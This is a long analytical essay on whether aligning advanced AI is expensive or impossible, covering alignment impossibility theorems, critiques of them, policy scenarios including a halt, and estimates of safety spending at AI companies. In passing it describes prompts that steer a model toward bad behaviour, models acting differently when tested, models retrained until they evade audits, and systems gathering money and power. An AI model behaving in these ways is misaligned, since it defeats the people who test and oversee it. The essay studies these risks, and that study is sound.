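Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more relevant result about prompts. They score a model's sentences on a chosen kind of behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and treat the model as a mixture of two components:

*P* = *αP₋* + (1 − *α*)*P₊*

Here *P₋* is the badly behaved component, *P₊* is the well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of *P₋* before the user types anything. The theorem assumes that *α* is above zero and that *P₋* behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that each sentence gives, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, *β*, about which component produced it.

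A prompt changes the weights of the components, much as evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. Some prompts shift the odds towards the bad component with each added sentence. Because *α* is not zero, a long enough prompt of this kind can overcome any starting odds and make the model behave almost exactly like its bad component. The main term in the required length is log(1/*α*)/*β*, so reducing the bad component from one part in a thousand to one part in a million through training only doubles this term.

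If its assumptions hold, the theorem therefore shows that training cannot give complete protection when it makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. It is less clear that real models meet those assumptions. Language models usually give almost any sentence some tiny probability, but the theorem assumes something stronger, that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt. Behaviour that scores as bad on this scale also need not be dangerous. A rude model, for example, may not know anything that would help a poisoner.

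Wolf and colleagues show that some common defences only lengthen the prompt needed for an attack. A fixed instruction to behave well lengthens it in proportion to the instruction's own length, and picking the best of *n* answers adds an amount that grows with log *n*. The theorem covers models whose weights stay fixed in use, but not a separate filter that can block every answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might also protect a model. That may be true, but the formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, so a shorter prompt might also work.

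Testing has a similar limit. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes all of them and fails catastrophically on some other input. The proof describes such a system but gives no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce one. Evidence that models behave differently when tested makes the possibility more worrying. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which training models on descriptions of evaluation procedures made them refuse more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks. Their scores might therefore overstate how safely they behave in ordinary use.

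In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broadest claim, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also cover easier ones. Weaker systems may still be controllable even if the hardest case has no solution, and Yampolskiy agrees that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

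Yampolskiy's central argument is that no arrangement gives people both control over AI and safety. If they keep control, they can give harmful orders, and if they hand it to the AI, they no longer have it. He illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One with some common sense pulls over at the side of the road, and one that understands the passenger's intentions finds a rest stop. A car with full authority drives to a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

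This argument shows that absolute obedience and absolute safety can conflict, but it is not a proof in the sense that Turing's is. Many arrangements lie between the two extremes. A system could follow most orders, refuse a few dangerous ones and always let people switch it off, giving up a little control and a little safety. Yampolskiy would object that losing even a little safety is too much when extinction is possible. His objection rests on a judgement about how much risk to accept, which a theorem cannot settle.

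Yampolskiy also reproduces an argument that even a proven safe AI would not solve the problem for the whole world. Someone could copy the program, remove its safeguards and release it, or build an equally capable system without them. The argument assumes that a safe system can exist and that nobody can stop the unsafe one from spreading, so whether it holds depends on security and law enforcement as much as on computer science.

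### When a complete check costs too much

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes what is impossible from what takes too much computing more clearly than most of this literature. It proves that no general procedure for certifying advanced AI can be infallible, complete and computationally manageable all at once. For systems with unlimited inputs, no procedure can always find the right answer, because of the undecidability that Turing and Rice discovered. A procedure can always find it for a fixed, finite system, but in the worst case needs an unmanageable amount of computing. The paper describes this finite problem as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

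Yao reaches a related result more simply, by building a system from a logical formula with *m* variables, each either true or false. The system acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem. One counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't, but every known general method for confirming that there are no counterexamples can take time that grows exponentially with *m*. Checking that an arbitrary system is perfectly safe must therefore be at least as hard.

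This proof is sound, but Yao overstates what it means for systems that may fail occasionally. If the formula is false for even one combination, the system fails on at least one input in 2ᵐ. The proof therefore works only when the tolerated failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. It doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion once *m* reaches 30, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Yao nevertheless writes that this tolerance, typical of aviation or medicine, falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. With 29 variables or fewer the proof does apply, but there are at most 537 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check one by one.

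For larger systems, random testing may be enough. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and the number of tests needed does not grow with *m*. The test inputs have to resemble those the system will meet in use, and the testers have to be able to recognise a failure. Both conditions are hard to meet for advanced AI, especially when attackers choose the inputs, but neither difficulty comes from the theorem.

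These complexity results also describe the hardest cases a general method could face. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, but engineers can prove it correct with a short argument because they know how its parts fit together. A trained neural network has no such convenient structure, which is a good reason to expect that verifying one would take a lot of effort. But a developer who designs a system with verification in mind may need much less effort than the worst case requires.

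Yao anticipates the objection that typical cases may be easier than the worst case. Programmers accept sorting methods that are slow in rare cases, but a powerful misaligned AI would search for the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. This is a good argument against relying on average behaviour once a system is misaligned or faces clever attackers. It is weaker on the earlier question of whether developers can build a system with no reason to look for such weaknesses.

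*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* groups several of these results under the claim that alignment is not solvable. It cites Agarwal (2026), who shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The undecidability result rules out a general method, however much computation is available. The NP-hardness result, like Yao's, leaves a method possible, but the computation it needs may become enormous. A check that takes longer than the age of the universe is useless in practice, though a better method or a simpler design could shorten it.

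### Whether training could find a safe system

Yao also argues that safe systems are so rare that training could never reach one. In the main version of the argument, Yao treats every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in space and claims that the safe points have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. If so, a setting chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe.

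The proof fails at an important step. Yao gives each system a safety margin, calls it safe if the margin is at least *ε*, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe system unsafe. But if a system has a margin of 2*ε*, continuity means that small enough changes leave the margin above *ε*. All the nearby systems are therefore safe too, and they fill a region with nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen systems, 0.372%, or about 186, met its safety threshold. The experiment used simpler systems and allowed a 1% failure rate, but random sampling should find no safe systems if the safe set has zero volume.

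Another theorem concludes that training will never pass through the safe region. It assumes that this region is extremely thin and that training paths avoid such regions, so it nearly assumes its conclusion. A related calculation assumes that only one of the possible functions of a few yes-or-no inputs is safe. With four inputs, that is one in 65,536, and the fraction shrinks rapidly as inputs are added. But every particular function is equally rare, including the one that adds numbers correctly, and engineers can still build an adder because they don't choose functions at random.

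Yao tries to show that alignment methods cannot remove every hidden fault by describing one that depends on a secret key. This fault appears on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. A fault with a rare trigger would be much more serious, but the proof does not use one. Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can fix. That claim fails if the list includes replacing the system with a program that refuses every request, because such a program is safe and the theorem does not require it to be useful.

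The argument about rare disasters is more practical. To learn from real examples of an event that happens once in a million cases, a developer needs at least about a million cases. Waiting for real examples of a global catastrophe is unacceptable. Developers can instead write artificial examples or study less serious failures of the same kind, but these may leave out something that matters in a real disaster. The shortage of real examples makes safety training more expensive and less reliable, but it is not the logical contradiction that Yao calls it.

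### Small failure rates at large scale

Engineers usually aim to make failures acceptably rare, and the theorems do not rule this out. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a checker for harmful programs could have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that a phone app will not set off a nuclear war.

A failure rate that sounds tiny may still be too high for a system that acts constantly. Yao considers an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions. It would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. The arithmetic is right but assumes that nothing stops a bad decision from becoming a catastrophe. If an independent monitor caught 999 out of every 1,000 failures, one would get through about every 32 years. With a thousand copies running at once,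 about 31 a year would get through. The monitor might also catch fewer, particularly if it were a similar model that overlooked the same problems.

Risk accumulates over time, as it does with scale. If advanced AI carried a constant 0.1% chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years. Any constant risk, however small, eventually becomes a near certainty, which is the best argument for Yampolskiy's refusal to accept partial safety.

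But the annual risk could fall over time. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the first decade would add at most 10 percentage points to the total, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The total chance of catastrophe would stay below 20% however long people used AI, even though the systems were never perfectly safe. A 20% chance is still far more than most people would accept, so the starting level matters as well as the rate of decline. Reducing the risk further each decade would also require continued spending, and would become harder if each new generation of systems brought dangers that earlier work did not address.

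## Telling an expensive problem from an impossible one

Nobody has proved whether making advanced AI safe is expensive or impossible, so people have to judge from how the research is going. This is difficult because researchers can get partial results for decades on either kind of problem. Better bearings helped inventors who wanted a wheel that would turn forever to make their wheels turn for longer, just as better valves helped engineers make steam boilers explode less often. Someone who looked only at the yearly improvement would have seen progress in both cases, although the engineers succeeded and the inventors never could have. Physicists settled the matter for the wheel by showing that friction always drains energy that nothing replaces. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what training can and cannot achieve.

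### A scale of difficulty

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP marked in between. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and mathematicians had worked on it for half a century when Olah drew the scale. The curve for Anthropic's opinion peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible.

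*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives rough numbers for these marks, most of them estimates from AI models. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 in all, which overlaps with the figure for steam engines. Past Apollo, the scale therefore measures how much the solution depends on a new idea, which a government cannot order as it ordered a Moon landing, rather than the amount of work.

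The post estimates that AI safety has received 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. Steam engine safety had received about that much by the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocket engineers had done about as much by 1950, when they were still test-firing captured German missiles. The author places alignment between the two and guesses that it is 10% to 20% done. But that percentage assumes that the remaining work resembles the work already done. If alignment needs an idea that nobody has had, most of the work so far may not have brought a solution closer.

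*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's range more finely, but three broad regions are enough to show what difficulty means for policy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes them as scenarios:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. Governments can concentrate on misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries, and have little need to pay for alignment.
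- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. This is where subsidies and spending rules matter most. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which governments and AI companies could afford between them.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. If the problem is merely close to impossible, the world could halt AI progress while safety research continues.

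### What evidence should change someone's mind

An observation helps tell these scenarios apart only if it is more likely in one than in another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that safety is cheap, a 50% chance that it is expensive and a 20% chance that it is impossible. Researchers then run an experiment that would succeed 90% of the time if safety is cheap, 60% if it is expensive and 10% if it is impossible. By Bayes' rule, a success lowers the chance that safety is impossible from 20% to about 3%, and a failure raises it to about 44%. If the experiment were 90% likely to succeed in all three cases, a success would leave that chance at 20%.

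Much of the good news about current models is closer to that uninformative kind of success. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, tried to work out which evidence had really come in. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger goes back to three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and to the chance of catastrophe he had given each in early 2024:

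- Pre-training alone might do it (5–10%). Much larger models had since shown little sign of this, and Hubinger lowered the figure to 1–5%.
- Later training might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%). This had happened, but only with characters that were easy to catch, because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward gathering money and power (20–25%). As of late 2025, developers had done too little of this training to test the idea.

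The clearest good news was thus about the danger that Hubinger had always thought least likely.

Others have changed their minds much more. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models better aligned than he had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that capabilities have improved smoothly, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. That smooth progress is evidence against the fear that developers could not recover from their first mistake. The evidence would be weaker in the two situations that worry Leike, where AI systems speed up AI research or do things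 that people cannot follow.

More informative experiments would reproduce the hard part of the problem, which is that people cannot check the model's work directly. Researchers can build a misaligned model, hide it among others and see whether auditors find it. Anthropic proposes a version in which one team, knowing every safeguard, tries to make a harmful model that gets past them all. If the team succeeds, the safeguards are inadequate, but its failure would be weaker evidence that they are adequate, because there are many kinds of misaligned model it did not try. Hubinger also wants researchers to predict the results of a new training method before seeing them, because accurate predictions would show understanding that trial and error does not.

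When developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same audits, they may end up with one that evades the audits. Anthropic thinks a handful of rounds could cause this if developers have only two or three auditing methods, though with many good ones they might run thousands before it happens. Consistent failure would be evidence for the pessimists. Under Anthropic's procedure, researchers who keep failing in the same way should change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

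Pessimists should make testable predictions too. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises a well-known book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for relying on parables instead of a theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair, because someone who expects the same observations as an optimist until disaster strikes can't claim today's observations as support. But a danger that gives no early warning is still possible, and today's observations couldn't rule it out.

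### Whether safety work makes the final failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask what follows if failure is certain in the end. They imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so by giving it to her the friend turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The three philosophers argue that safety work may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

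1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work. The argument does not apply to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

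Cappelen and colleagues answer optimists who deny that failure is certain by arguing that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that safety requires precision while damage doesn't, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the wall. If AI helps build the safeguards, safety might keep pace with danger on average, but one period of falling behind would be enough for a disaster.

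These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk shrinks fast enough over time, the cumulative risk can stay below 100%, and people could also stop building stronger systems. A reader commenting online on the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The objection seems right about this premise, because saying that failure is certain already means that success is impossible.

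When failure is uncertain, a safety measure can be worthwhile even if it makes the worst outcome worse. For example, a measure that triples the harm of a failure but cuts the chance of one from 90% to 20% reduces expected harm by a third.

The third premise depends on what developers would do without the safety work. Another commenter pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising alignment method. If so, developers will go just as far without the safety work. The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, which customers value, may well lead developers to go further, while an audit that persuades a developer to stop has the opposite effect.

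Two other replies accept that a failure will come. One is to reduce the harm, for instance by limiting what a failing system can reach. Cappelen and colleagues think that perfect mitigation is as unlikely as perfect prevention, but they grant that some safety measures could make a failure both less likely and less severe. Such measures could be worth having even if AI becomes more capable.

The remaining reply concerns what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI disasters may be connected, since a technology that seems safe attracts more funding and may reach its final disaster sooner.

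The climber could also come down. One commenter observed that the analogy leaves out a halt, the main safety measure some researchers propose. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research among their argument's possible implications. If all four premises are true, a halt is much better than withholding safety work, because withholding it helps only by bringing on an early disaster that kills 10,000 people instead of a later one that kills more.

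### Comparing policies without knowing the answer

Governments have to choose a policy before they know how difficult the problem is. The table below illustrates the choice between two policies with invented figures, using the same 30%, 50% and 20% as before. The first is a spending rule, which makes developers invest in safety without requiring them to slow down. The second adds a delay to give the research time to work.

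| If safety is | Chance | Catastrophe risk with a spending rule | Catastrophe risk with spending plus delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Expensive | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Impossible | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall | 100% | 44.6% | 24.6% |

Each overall figure is an average weighted by the probability of each case, so the risk with a spending rule is 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 44.6%. Delay lowers this by 20 percentage points, all from the expensive case. Of the remaining 24.6%, 19 points come from the impossible case, where neither money nor delay helps.

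Only refusing to build the dangerous system can remove those 19 points, so the choice between delay and a halt depends largely on how likely someone thinks it is that the problem is impossible to solve. If someone rules that out and keeps the other two probabilities in the same ratio, spending plus delay leaves a 7% risk. Many people would still find that unacceptable, but more money or time could reduce it further.

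### The case for a halt

The best-known advocates of a halt do not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to overcome in 100 years. As an example of slow progress, he notes that for decades most neural networks passed their signals through a complicated function that worked badly with many layers, until researchers found and adopted a much better one that simply turns negative numbers into zero. He argues that the solutions to alignment might look equally simple in a future textbook, but that developers will have to use today's clumsy methods on the first attempt that really matters.

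This position divides the impossible row of the table in two. Suppose that half of that 20% covers the case where present methods cannot solve the problem but a halt of several decades could, cutting the risk in that half to 10%. The overall risk would then be 16.1% instead of 24.6%, even if the world built superintelligence afterwards.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Under their proposal, countries might lift the pause once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They doubt that AI systems could do the alignment research during a short pause, because early systems may be too weak to solve the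 problem and stronger ones may be misaligned.

They also argue for stopping early, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. The longer governments wait, the more chips spread and the harder they become to track.

Yampolskiy thinks the control problem has no solution, so he has reason to want a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he told a conference in Seoul that developers could still get much of the benefit of AI by building narrow tools for particular problems, such as protein folding. Yet he still calls for more safety funding because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", as Berlinski (2023) quotes him in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* If that is right, the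 95% in the table should fall a little as spending rises, though not to a level he would accept.

Campaigners go further than MIRI's researchers in dismissing slower development. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article by Miotti, the head of the non-profit ControlAI, argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction. In the table, this is true only if safety is cheap or impossible. If it is expensive, delay cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, and a campaigner who opposes delay on principle would give up that reduction.

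### What a halt would cost and whether it could hold

A halt gives up whatever good the forbidden systems would have done. If safety turns out to be cheap, the world would lose decades of possible medical and scientific progress to avoid a 2% risk, and some people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Yampolskiy's narrow tools would recover part of this loss, but nobody knows how much, because general systems are attractive mainly because they could solve problems nobody has built a tool for. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo benefits, end the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry. It would also give governments powers to monitor chips and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous in every respect, including the concentration of power.

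The agreement would also have to last a long time. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, describes AI development as a race that no single player can stop, since each country gains by continuing while the others hold back. Better algorithms would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a limit on training would have to be nearly 60,000 times lower to keep out the same systems, so low that inspectors would have to check home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well. They would also ban any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They concede that a secret state project or a country outside the agreement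 could still break the halt, and that leaders who feared this might abandon it themselves.

Political support may not arrive in time either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win one. Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). An accident large enough to unite rival governments might also be too large to recover from.

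We can use the table to calculate how reliable a halt would need to be. Suppose a halt prevents catastrophe entirely if it holds, but if it collapses, developers rush to make up lost time and the risk is 44.6%, the same as for spending without delay. The halt is then less risky than spending plus delay if its chance of holding is above about 45%. This threshold rises to 78% for someone who rules out impossibility and falls to 20% for someone who gives impossibility a 50% chance. Counting the lost benefits would raise all three thresholds.

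## What is spent on AI safety now

Spending on AI safety appears to be a few billion dollars in 2026, based on partial figures that measure different things. No reliable total exists. By comparison, Amazon alone raised its planned capital spending for the year to $220 billion, according to The Signal, an AI newsletter.

### What the largest developers disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives one of the few figures on safety spending from inside a frontier developer. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety. For research directed by AI agents, the share was 12%. Safety work here covers alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones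 para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. But the figures cover a single week, and Anthropic measured them itself. It plans to let outside evaluators check future figures.

Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety could have 6% of the computing power but a much larger share of the staff. For example, if a company has 200 safety researchers and 800 capability researchers, and each safety researcher uses a quarter as much computing power as a capability researcher, then safety has 20% of the researchers and just under 6% of the computing power.

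Investors have learned little about how much Anthropic spends on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale and found no figure for safety spending. The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain. Anthropic then filed its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed ten main points from the filing, none of which was a safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

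The filing allows a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the July week was typical, safety research used less than $540 million of that, since the 6% applies only to research and much of the computing power serves customers. This estimate excludes salaries. In 2025, computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so a figure for computing alone leaves out more than 40% of what the company spends.

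The best available count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers how many people they employed on safety, and they declined to answer. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

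Glass.ai tried to count generously, including people with vague job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in schemes that pay outsiders to report software faults. It probably still missed some staff. Anthropic said that its count of 119 "materially understates" the number working to reduce risk, because safety is part of every important team's work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three supplied a better number. Companies also vary widely around the average. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three.

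### What publications reveal about effort

A company's publications are easier to count than its staff. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's publications that was about safety had changed.

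The result is a trend for each company rather than a single percentage. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. However, the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, so the data hardly support a firm ranking.

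The apparent fall at Anthropic may partly reflect where it publishes. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed to add it to a later version. Anthropic may also have begun to write more about its products without doing less safety research. The comparison with Google DeepMind is skewed because that company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

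Even a complete list of publications would be a poor guide to effort. Finke's method gives a short blog post the same weight as a large team's year-long project. Another commenter noted that companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret but are more willing to publish safety research. Safety could therefore make up most of a company's publications but little of its budget. Some safety work stays secret too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which found 80 relevant papers published by three leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024, notes that publishing security techniques can help the people those techniques are meant to stop.

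Conference papers are better evidence about the wider research field. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research data project at Georgetown University, found in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety remained a very small part of AI research through 2023, despite fast growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers). The 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third was still to come.

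Those papers cover some topics far more than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and nine are about controlling possibly misaligned systems. But much safety research appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts, which the count leaves out.

### Grants and public money

Charitable funding has grown quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these figures for the largest funders. The staff column counts only people who work on AI safety grants.

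| Funder | Granted in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Including smaller funders, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is much less certain. For Longview, the bulletin doubles the amount for the first half of the year, and for Macroscopic it relies on a job advertisement. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million when the bulletin appeared, and its programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives to another, which inflates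 the totals. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, however, is too low because it leaves out grants that were not made public.

Governments contribute far less to this kind of research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* describes it as the world's largest government-backed alignment programme, with £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some include computing power. As part of the project, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026) is funding four studies that draw on fields such as game theory and physics, with $165,000 for one year and a possible second.

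Running the institutes costs more than these grants. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024.

A deliberately generous estimate of total safety spending is about $5.5 billion, or 2.5% of Amazon's planned capital spending. This includes $1.8 billion in grants and assumes that each of the 373 safety staff costs $1 million, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend as much on computing for safety research as the upper limit for Anthropic, about $1.1 billion a year. Not all of Amazon's money goes to AI, but other technology companies are investing heavily too. The assumption about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is a guess and could be wrong by a large factor, though the result fits Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's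 estimate that capability receives tens to hundreds of times as much money as safety.

### Why the totals disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health and keep AI tools secure, while the conference study put fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. One commenter on Finke's study argued that none of the companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction, so their total would be zero if only such work counted.

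Companies can also choose how to count work that serves both safety and another purpose, such as training a model to follow instructions. If 5% of a company's research is purely about safety and another 15% serves both purposes, the company could report 5%, 20% or anything between. Anthropic used the strictest rule for work that served both purposes equally, but a rival could use a looser one and appear to care more about safety.

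Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing*, propose a common definition for rules that would limit computing power spent on capability. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because companies could then not use their remaining computing power for safety. Their definition would understate safety spending, so it is less suited to a survey of safety budgets than to a limit on capability.

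Computing power often goes unpriced as well. A grant that comes with free access to chips appears in the totals only at its cash value. Companies can also count the cost of safeguards as part of the cost of running a product. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. An accountant could reasonably record the cost of that screening under safety, security or ordinary operations.

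In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job by purpose, measured in hours of chip time, and publish the totals. They warn that basic logs would not be reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to misreport. They think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. These logs would make companies' figures comparable, but they would not count delays that companies accept for safety. Anthropic disclosed in a public filing that it postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns. That delay may have cost more than many research projects, but none of the figures above include it.

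### The 20% pledge and the call for one third

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team aimed to work out within that time how to align superintelligence. It planned to hand much of the work to an automated researcher, as Leike still proposes, which is why the promise concerned computing power rather than staff. OpenAI published no calculation showing that 20% was the right amount.

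Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20%.

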